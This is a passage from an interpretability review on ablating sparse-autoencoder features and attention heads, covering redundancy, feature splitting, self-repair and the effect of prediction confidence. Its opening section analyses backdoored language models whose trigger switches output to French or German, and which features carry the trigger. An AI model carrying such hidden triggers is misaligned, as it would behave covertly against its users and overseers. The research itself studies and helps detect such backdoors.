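An earlier analysis from the same research group may explain this concentration. In the 8B model, the French trigger's signal passes through a single position, the last token of the trigger, before later layers turn it into French words, so all later steps depend on the features at that position. The features' location within the model also mattered. At layer 15, features in attention and MLP outputs detected the triggers perfectly in some autoencoders, but removing them lowered the switching rate by at most 4 points. Only residual stream features had a large effect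 at that layer.

The autoencoders may exaggerate the concentration. Those behind the strongest results at layer 15 were trained to average one active feature per token. If only one feature is active at the bottleneck, it will carry whatever the autoencoder preserves of the trigger, even if the model spreads the signal over many directions. Antoun and colleagues also trained residual-stream autoencoders with about five active features per token at this layer. Inserting those into the model reduced the switching rate to between 0 and 33 percent before any features were removed, below the 50 percent they require for a valid test.

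General damage to the model is a less likely explanation. In the strongest runs, the model could still write ordinary text after all ten features were removed, continuing 97 percent of the German-trigger prompts and 89 percent of the French-trigger prompts in English.

Features that are necessary for producing German may not be sufficient to produce it. In the run where removing the ten features eliminated German completely, strengthening any one of them on an ordinary English prompt never produced German. In the corresponding French run, strengthening one feature produced French on 89 percent of prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to produce because it made up less than 1 percent of the training text.

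### Every combination of three features

The most systematic comparison is Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, a model of gene expression rather than language. For each of eight feature triplets, Kendiukhov tested the removal of each feature alone, each pair and all three together on 200 cells. The redundancy ratios were 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets.

If the features in a triplet had equal effects, these ratios would mean that removing the second feature adds 48 percent of the effect it has when removed alone, and removing the third adds 29 percent. When all three were removed together, 94.1 percent of about 5,000 effects on features in a later layer were smaller than the sum of the three single effects, and only 0.14 percent were larger.

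Kendiukhov attributes this to features of the same biological pathway carrying the same information. But one of the eight triplets mixed features for DNA damage and cell division, and its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triplets from a single pathway. With only one mixed triplet the comparison is weak, but it suggests that the overlap may have little to do with shared biological content. The experiment also didn't measure the model's output, so it doesn't show whether any prediction depended on the three features in a triplet.

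### Removing features from a probe

Some ablations change only the input to a separate classifier and don't affect the model's answer. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) study AI agents that decide at each step whether to call an external tool, such as a search or a calculation. They feed autoencoder features from two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, into a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the step requires a tool. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero and run the probe again.

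This tests which features the probe needs. Tatsat and Shater say so themselves, and leave interventions on the model's own decision to future work. The probe's score has a simple form:

log-odds that a tool is needed = sum of (weight × feature strength) + constant

Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's term from the probe's log-odds, so the effects of several removals add up. The redundancy ratio in log-odds is therefore exactly 1, whatever the model does internally. The probe's yes-or-no answer can still stay the same after each single removal and flip after a joint one, but only because the total crosses a threshold, as in the five-feature example.

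A difference between GPT-OSS and Gemma on this test would also be hard to interpret, because the two probes use different autoencoders and read six layers in one model and four in the other. The probes may also be trained with different penalties on large weights. A lasso penalty tends to put the weight on a few features, while a ridge penalty spreads it over features that carry similar information. One probe might therefore depend on a few features and the other on many, even if the two models decide in the same way.

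### What separates harmless removals from fatal ones?

Whether the removed features are relevant to the prompt matters more than their number, which explains very little. Removing nine features destroyed the trigger-word skill, while removing 256 made no difference to the Mary-and-John task. The name features each supported one answer out of 16, and the 256 shared features apparently represented the sentence template. The features that Hoang and colleagues removed were active on nearly every prompt of their task, as were the best trigger features.

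The effect of removing a feature also depends on its position in the computation. The backdoor features, and probably the animacy connections, lie on a path that the relevant information has to take, so removing them keeps that information from reaching later components. The name features sit near the end of GPT-2's computation, where several components promote the same name, so removing one leaves most of that name's lead intact.

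Three of these studies removed the same features both one at a time and together, and none found a redundancy ratio far above 1, as backups would produce. Munigety's features give a ratio of about 0.9 (0.39 divided by 0.42), which is close to additive, though mostly because the features act on different prompts. In the strongest backdoor results, the ratio is at most 1.02 to 1.18. Kendiukhov's ratios are well below 1. The ratio could still be high on the trigger-word and animacy tasks, where joint removal has a large effect, because the size of that effect alone doesn't show whether nine features replace one another or a single feature produces nearly all of it.

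## Is the redundancy in the model or in the list of features?

A sparse autoencoder divides a model's activations into features, and another autoencoder may divide the same activations differently. This may be why the damage in Hoang and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. So when a prediction survives the loss of a feature, the model may have another way to produce it, or the autoencoder's list of features may include the same signal more than once.

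### One direction, two features

Feature splitting means that a dictionary uses several features to represent what one feature could. Suppose a layer writes a signal of strength 4 along a single direction, and each unit of strength adds one logit to the answer, for a total of 4. The strongest rival has 1.5 logits, so the margin is 2.5. One dictionary represents the signal with a single feature of strength 4. Another uses two features, A and B, with the same direction and a strength of 2 each. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

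| Removed | Signal that remains | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2.5 | Stays |
| The single feature | 0 | −1.5 | Flips |
| A or B | 2 | 0.5 | Stays |
| A and B | 0 | −1.5 | Flips |

The model is the same in both cases, but the single feature is individually necessary while neither A nor B is, and the smallest flip set grows from one feature to two. Removing A is equivalent to halving the single feature.

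The redundancy ratio in logits is 1 (4 divided by 2 + 2), so A and B look additive. But suppose a later neuron reads this direction and adds 4 logits when the signal is at least 2, and none when it is zero. Removing A or B alone then has no effect, while removing both lowers the output by 4 logits. A and B now look like a perfect OR arrangement, even though the model has one direction and one neuron reading it.

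Two features can compensate for each other's removal only if both are active on the same prompt. Ablating one subtracts its term and leaves the other features at that layer unchanged, so if the second feature was inactive, it stays inactive.

### How common are shared directions?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and called two features redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, while a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If features A and B had a cosine of 0.7 and a strength of 2 each, their combined signal along A's direction would be 3.4. Removing A would leave 1.4, or 41 percent of the signal, compared with half if the directions were identical.

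A feature's dominance is its average share of the total activation on an input. In standard autoencoders, 26.1 percent of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within the most dominant quarter of the dictionary. Counting partners anywhere in the dictionary raises this to 93.3 percent, though some of those partners may be active too rarely to substitute for the dominant feature. The two figures also vary with the autoencoder's design. They were 40.3 and 65.7 percent for BatchTopK autoencoders, and 25.0 and 33.6 percent for Matryoshka autoencoders.

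A shared direction is only half of what the example requires. In a separate sample of pairs above the 0.7 threshold, Zhang and Wang checked where the two features were active:

| Tokens on which the two features are active | Average share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 29.9% |
| One feature's tokens mostly contained in the other's | 15.3% |
| Partly overlapping | 33.3% |
| Largely separate | 21.5% |

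Pairs in the top row can behave like A and B, but those in the bottom row rarely can. On most prompts only one feature in a bottom-row pair is active, so removing it removes everything the pair contributes. Averaging over many prompts may still make these features look unimportant, as with Munigety's name features.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether paired features have the same effect, using one pair from an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine of 0.74, but in a sample of text they were active 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each direction, scaled to equal length, to 18 prompts on which neither feature was active. The two directions raised the logit for "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, and the pattern of changes across prompts was nearly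 the same (a cosine of 0.94). Directions from unrelated features of similar frequency raised the logit by much less.

This evidence is limited because it covers only one pair of features and one target word, which the researchers found by exploration before fixing the prompts. It also tests the effect of adding a direction, not removing one. The two features are so seldom active together that if one were removed, the other would usually not be active to carry the signal.

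### Features that only look necessary

Splitting can also exaggerate a feature's importance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a few extremely large values dominate the middle layers. In those layers, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lies along one direction. Their autoencoders rebuilt that direction from 38 to 106 features per model, and almost none of these recurred when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random seed.

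The features are only partly aligned with the dominant direction, so their components in other directions have to cancel out. Suppose the model's signal is (10, 0), and the dictionary represents it as (5, 3) plus (5, −3). Removing either feature leaves 3 or −3 in the second coordinate, which was 0 in the model's signal. Removing both leaves (0, 0). If later layers are sensitive to the second coordinate and barely respond to the size of the first, removing one feature does damage but removing both does little. The redundancy ratio is then below 1, the opposite of what A and B produce.

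Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each important feature that lies outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole feature. The features whose removal does the most damage are therefore often artefacts of a particular training run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

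Penalizing large feature strengths raised the share of recurring features in the top 50 from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. But it also raised the number of features partly aligned with the direction from 65 to 1,307 per run, and most of them now recurred. A feature can therefore appear reliably in every dictionary and still be one of many that share a direction.

### Does a feature's ablation carry over to another dictionary?

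Two features can point in similar directions but be active in different places, so removing them may not have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this by removing a feature from an image encoder, separately removing the closest match found by an autoencoder trained with another seed, and comparing the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

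In three settings with different encoders, layers and dictionary sizes, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. When the second autoencoder had random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. At the layer with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 closely matched pairs still failed, even though the directions the features write and the directions they respond to both had cosines above 0.7.

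If splitting explained most of the failures, a combination of features from the second dictionary should reproduce the ablation where a single match does not. Li tried combining up to eight features, and then tried a weighted sum of all the features, which raised the shares only to 13, 43 and 72 percent. So the two dictionaries seem to divide the activations differently, instead of one subdividing the other's features. The study did not include language models, so this may not hold for them.

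### Inferring the features that a circuit omits

Cluster resampling is an ablation method that deliberately discounts features whose values other features reveal. It was developed for a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a few features to keep at a given layer and token.
2. Search the training text for tokens on which the kept features have similar values.
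3. Copy the omitted features' values from those tokens and run the rest of the model.
4. Repeat with several such tokens, and accept the omission if the average KL divergence from the original output stays below a threshold.

This roughly halved the size of the circuits. In one example, the circuit had 20 features, compared with 59 under zero ablation, at a similar KL divergence.

The smaller circuit shows that the omitted features are predictable, but the model may still depend on them. If A and B always have the same strength, keeping A is enough to infer that B should be 2. Cluster resampling then restores B's contribution, and the answer keeps its full margin of 2.5. A 20-feature circuit of this kind is therefore not a sufficient set in the usual sense, because estimates of the missing features still contribute to the answer. Predictability also doesn't show where the redundancy comes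 from. Two features may rise and fall together because the dictionary has split one direction, or because the model represents two separate properties that tend to occur together in text.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so training a larger dictionary doesn't add more of them. Researchers had often avoided them because circuits made of neurons seemed much larger than circuits made of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to earlier comparisons using the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which required circuits about 100 times as large as those made of the neurons inside the layer. Ranking components with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed most of the remaining gap with feature circuits.

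In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Circuits made of autoencoder features were about as small. If splitting greatly inflated feature circuits, we would expect the neuron circuits to be smaller. The comparison is indirect, though, because one feature can involve several neurons and one neuron can serve several features, which could offset the effect of any splitting on circuit size.

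A single neuron can also have a large effect. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, in 50 variations. Rescaling one neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The traced circuit for the question about Dallas had 257 neurons.

Redundancy also appears in studies that use no dictionary, where splitting can't explain it. GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, and Oskin sometimes found two sets of neurons and attention channels that were each sufficient and had no members in common.

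Some transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 public transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers.

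There was little duplication among neuron features. In a 262,000-feature transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the median matched neuron had two features, usually one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. Redundancy between features that match different neurons is therefore more likely to be in the model than in the list of features.

The remaining features are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features alone scored about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, many of these other features had stayed close to their random starting directions. If ablating one of them has no effect, we may learn more about the transcoder than about the model.

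Some transcoder features do seem to correspond to something real in the model. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated uses are active at one layer, while the transcoder has features specifically for red that combine two to four neurons.

### What happens to the count in a larger dictionary?

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of five sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, twice each with different seeds, and counted the features with a close match in the second run:

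| Features in the transcoder | Recur in the second run | Match a single neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as large only doubled the number of recurring features, to 22,000, so their share of the dictionary fell from about 30 to 2 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that this number is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The similarity may be a coincidence, since fewer than half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder match a neuron.

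These transcoders allow 64 active features per token, however many features they have in total. A larger transcoder therefore has different features to remove on a given token, but no more of them. Autoencoders without a fixed limit on active features can spread a signal over more features as they grow.

The share of features with a redundant partner does not rise steadily with dictionary size either. Among the most dominant quarter of features in Zhang and Wang's standard autoencoders for GPT-2 small, 5 percent had a redundant partner in the same quarter in dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 features, and 10 percent did in a dictionary of 65,536. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the share went from 21 to 17 to 29 percent as the dictionary grew. Li's ablations were less reproducible in a larger dictionary. At the same layer of the same encoder, 70 percent of pairs passed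 with 3,072 features and 41 percent with 6,144.

A count of necessary features therefore depends on the dictionary's size and type as well as on the prediction.

### Telling the two apart

Researchers can test this by removing the shared direction instead of the features. In the example with A and B, subtracting the activation's whole component along their direction removes all 4 units of signal and flips the answer, whichever dictionary the researcher started with. If a real prediction doesn't change, other directions or other parts of the model must be supporting it. Feature directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of its neighbours, and the test needs a control that removes equally large components along other directions.

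Researchers could also group features that share a direction and are active on the same tokens, then remove one group at a time. If splitting caused the apparent redundancy, removing a single group should do as much damage as removing the full set of features, and the number of groups needed should be similar across dictionaries. Researchers could also check this by repeating the ablation with neurons or attention heads. Finding the same features across seeds is weaker evidence, because the features in Delisle and Tan's experiment recurred even when many were partly aligned with one direction.

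None of these studies measured how much of the redundancy in language model ablations comes from splitting. Zhang and Wang compared directions and activity without ablating the pairs, and Li ablated pairs only in image encoders.

Measuring the other components after removing a feature can also distinguish the two cases. A twin feature at the same layer still contributes exactly what it did before, whereas a backup component in a later layer can change its output. If later components contribute more to the answer after the removal, the model itself is compensating.

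## Do other components take over when one is removed?

In the five-feature example, removing one feature left the other four unchanged. Their combined contribution was already enough to produce the answer, so the redundancy existed before the removal. In a real model, a removal can also change how much later components contribute. Researchers call these changes self-repair when they make up for part of the loss. A later component may start to raise the answer's logit, or it may only stop lowering it. The logits may also recover a little through rescaling alone. These effects have different consequences for how many components a prediction needs.

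### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two numbers. One is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation. The other is the change in the component's direct effect, which is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit. If nothing later in the model responded, the two would be equal, so

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

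Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits. In the five-feature example, self-repair is zero however many features the researcher removes. It can be negative when later components depended on the head and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the effect while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail at the task, but the correct name's lead fell by only 5 percent. They then looked for heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

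These eight heads did different things in the intact model. Four already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So "backup" describes what the heads did after the removal, and some were already active before it.

The two negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's score, also depend on input from the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced that input with activations from prompts about unrelated people. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, and no longer lowered the correct name's score more than the wrong one's. Removing the name movers therefore weakens this suppression of the correct name, as well as removing much of the support for it.

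Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so that the network learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout during training can't explain all self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The name refers to the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

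In one study, researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top token. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect would suggest. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it.

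In the paper's examples, ablating an important attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers normally lower the top token's score, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits.

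The share of the response that came from reduced erasure depended on depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variation in how later layers responded. Almost all of the response at that depth came from reduced erasure, so much of the Hydra effect is not one layer taking over another's function.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why ablation alone can't separate the two. A component has output x, which normally equals some input u, and a later component adds a response to it:

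final output = x + response

Under pure erasure, the response is −x, so the final output is always 0. Under pure self-repair, the response is 0 while x is intact and u once x is removed, so the final output is always u. Removing x leaves the final output unchanged in both cases, because under erasure the component never had any influence on it, and under self-repair a replacement supplies all of the output after the removal.

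It is unclear why a model would learn to survive ablations, which never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would act as a natural form of dropout.

### Rescaled logits and quieter neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a single task, and removed individual heads instead of whole layers. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in many late heads and in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, the repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

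Some of it turned out to involve no change in any component, only the inflation of the logits that occurs when a removal shrinks the residual stream. If S is the stream's size before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a token's logit of 15. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.29 logits counts as self-repair. But if a competing token has a logit of 12 and the head contributes nothing to it, the margin between the two tokens falls from 3 to 2.55, so most of this self-repair disappears when the researcher measures the margin.

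On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, rescaling made up for around 30 percent of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda capped each value between 0 and 100 percent to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. The replacement value also affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resampled values, 99 percent with means and 100 percent with zeros.

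Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often had large effects of this kind. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. However, different neurons had these large effects on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in both directions.

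Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer updates it to reduce the error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first to do it also adds a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. As evidence, the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, and they start to do so on the Mary-and-John task if they receive the stream that the regular name movers normally read. But heads that perform more basic steps, such as induction heads, don't seem to undergo self-repair, so the hypothesis probably covers only some kinds of work.

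### Half of the predicted loss

Oskin measured how much the rest of the model compensates when whole sets of components are removed. Without compensation, removing a set would lower the answer's logit by the sum of its members' contributions. In the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, the logit fell by 42 percent of that sum for the top 4 components, 50 percent for the top 16 and 47 percent for the top 64. The percentage changed little as the set grew, so the rest of the model still compensated when more of the components that support the answer were removed together.

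Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, but part of it may be rescaling, because these are raw logits. The answer's logit was typically 12.3, so shrinking the stream by 5 percent would by itself add about 0.6 to it. Removing a component can also damage later ones that rely on it, so the missing 50 to 58 percent is the repair minus any such damage.

### Ablation as a dose

All these studies compare an intact model with one that has lost a component. With only those two conditions, we can't tell whether a later component switches on after the loss or had been responding to the first component all along, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually.

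The researchers asked four models from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail, and for each model kept the pairs it classified correctly. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 53 to 57 percent.

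The dose, written λ, describes how much of the core's true-or-false signal remains when a researcher sets its activation to a value v:

λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal, and setting it to 2 gives −1, which reverses the signal.

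Zero ablation gives this neuron a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of deleting it. Mean ablation can also fail to delete the signal. If the neuron's average over all statements is 4.5, the dose for this pair is 0.25. But for a pair with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same average gives a dose of 2.5, which strengthens the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from the same task changes almost nothing if the other prompt has the same answer, and reverses the signal if it has the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues argue that uncontrolled doses explain much of the noise in earlier studies, although they didn't test this on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used.

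### Counterweights and relays

To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose, then swapped the later component's activation for its value on the opposite statement. The resulting fall in the correct answer's lead is the component's contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the correct answer and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the results came close to a straight line:

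E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes it.

The researchers tested 81 later components, two-thirds of them single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, since the researchers had selected components that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "fake". These fitted values, in logits, show how three of the 68 behave:

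| Component | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, Qwen, layer 27 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Counterweight, Mistral, layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Relay, Qwen, layer 27 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

The first counterweight is a neuron that lowers the correct answer's lead by 2.95 logits in the intact model, but by only 1.79 when a researcher removes the core's signal. The difference is the part of its effect that depended on that signal. The neuron still applies the same function to its inputs and still lowers the lead, so it hasn't compensated for the removal, although someone who saw its contribution rise by 1.16 logits might think it had.

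The Mistral neuron looks much more like a backup. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the correct answer once the signal is gone. According to the fitted law, its contribution in the intact model is near zero because its constant support of 0.095 logits happens to cancel its opposition to the core. A counterweight therefore doesn't have to oppose the answer, since the term is defined only by the slope. A backup that grows steadily stronger as the main component weakens would have the same slope.

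### How strong is the evidence for the law?

The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range. The gradual response is evidence against components switching on only after a large loss, since their response would have stayed flat and then risen. But the results don't establish that the response is a straight line, because a slightly curved line predicted them considerably better and the 68 components were chosen for having a slope, regardless of how well a line fit them. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

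The coupling also appears to exist before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured from the weights alone how closely the vector a core neuron writes matches what each later component reads. Ranking the components by this match roughly reproduced their ranking by the size of γ, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the match couldn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlated about equally well with a component's contribution in the intact model.

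Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent counterweight in each of three models and found that rescaling by normalisation could account for at most 4.5 percent of the change in contribution, or 0.6 percent for doses within the natural range. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why several counterweights switched from opposition to support. These results don't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because the experiments differed. Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit after replacing a head's output with unrelated values, which tends to shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, and they replaced one meaningful signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the stream. They say their limit doesn't apply to deletion.

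The main experiments cover one true-or-false task and read the answer at one token. As a second test, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven counteracted the change. These were five backup heads, the third name mover (10.0) and negative head 10.7, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. The last head, negative head 11.10, had a nonlinear response, which became nearly linear when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

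Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This agrees with *Copy Suppression* for the negative heads. The negative slopes for the five backups show that these heads respond gradually to the name movers, but a head that gradually takes over the copying would give the same result. The response's strength was related to the heads' query weights, which help determine where they attend, but not to their key or value weights. This would also fit Rushing and Nanda's idea that later heads detect whether the job has been done. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law doesn't describe components that ignore the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, and that they haven't ruled these out.

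### What self-repair does to the count

The difference between the explanations matters most when a researcher wants to know which components a prediction needs. Suppose the answer leads by 2.4 logits and a head contributes 3 logits to that lead, but removing the head lowers the lead by only 0.9, so the self-repair is 2.1 logits. A later component could cause this either as a backup that contributes nothing until the head is removed and then adds 2.1 logits, or as an opponent that subtracts 2.1 logits while the head is working and nothing after it is removed.

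| Removed | Lead if the later component is a backup | Lead if it is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The head | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The later component | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Both | −0.6 | 1.5 |

The head is not individually necessary in either case. If the later component is a backup, the two are jointly necessary, and a researcher who removes only the head will miss this. If it is an opponent, removing it as well as the head makes no further difference. The head then matters less than its 3 logits would imply, because 2.1 of them only cancelled opposition that the head itself had caused. Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because the lead grows only if that component is an opponent.

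If the repair comes from rescaling, there is no second component to find. Besides measuring the margin, researchers can hold the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit searches in general, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so those components should still stand out. This is less reassuring for researchers studying whether the predicted token changes, because even partial repair can keep the margin above zero.

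Removing several components together solves the problem only if they include the ones that compensate. Backups and counterweights are unlikely to be among the top contributors in the intact model, because a backup contributes little and a counterweight may contribute a negative amount. This may be one reason Oskin's flip test, which removes only top contributors, left some predictions unchanged, though Oskin didn't test this explanation.

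The dose law suggests how to choose the missing members. Once the core's signal is gone, λ is 0 and a component's contribution is its own term. The Mistral neuron's term is positive, so it supports the answer and removing it would do further damage. Removing the Qwen counterweight would make the answer more secure because its term is negative, even though its contribution rose far more than the neuron's after the ablation. A search for the smallest flip set must therefore account for whether each remaining component supports or opposes the answer after the first removal. The growth score that *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses to find backup heads doesn't show this, because it measures the overall change in the output regardless of which token is right.

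## Why might the number of necessary features depend on confidence?

A confident prediction has a large margin between the logits of the top token and the runner-up, at least 4.6 logits at 99 percent confidence. Removing any one feature is then less likely to change the predicted token, so confident predictions should tend to have fewer individually necessary features, even though overturning them takes more removals. The number of features that carry the prediction may not change at all.

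### The same features against a stronger or weaker rival

If the five features still add 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 logits to the answer, but the rival gets 6.5 logits instead of 2.5, the margin is 1.5. The answer's probability is then 82 percent, provided no other token has a real chance. Removing the 3-logit feature lowers the margin to −1.5, and removing the 2-logit feature lowers it to −0.5, so either removal flips the answer. Removing a 1-logit feature leaves a margin of 0.5, which keeps the answer the same. Two features are therefore individually necessary, and the smallest flip set has one member.

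With the original push of 2.5, which gave a margin of 5.5 and a probability of 99.6 percent, no feature was individually necessary and the smallest flip set had three members. As confidence rises, the number of individually necessary features falls from two to zero and the smallest flip set grows from one member to three, even though the features haven't changed. These results are consistent because a one-member flip set exists exactly when some feature is individually necessary.

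The carrying set contains all five features in both cases, because the four largest contributions add up to only 7, short of the 7.2 needed to reach 90 percent of 8. Support for the rival doesn't change the set, because Oskin defines it only by contributions to the predicted token's logit.

If the features' effects add up and all push toward the answer, three rules give the counts:

- A feature is individually necessary if its push exceeds the margin.
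- The smallest flip set consists of the largest features, added in order until their combined push exceeds the margin.
- The carrying set depends only on how evenly the features divide the total push.

At most one feature can be individually necessary when the answer's total push is more than twice the rival's. The margin is then more than half the answer's total push, so a necessary feature must supply more than half of that total, and two features can't both do so.

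### Redundancy or concentration?

A prediction can also become more confident because one feature is very strong or because more features support it. The table compares these possibilities, again assuming only one serious rival.

| Prediction | Features | Rival's push | Margin | Probability | Individually necessary | Smallest flip set | Carrying set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
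| Weak rival | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 0 | 3 | 5 |
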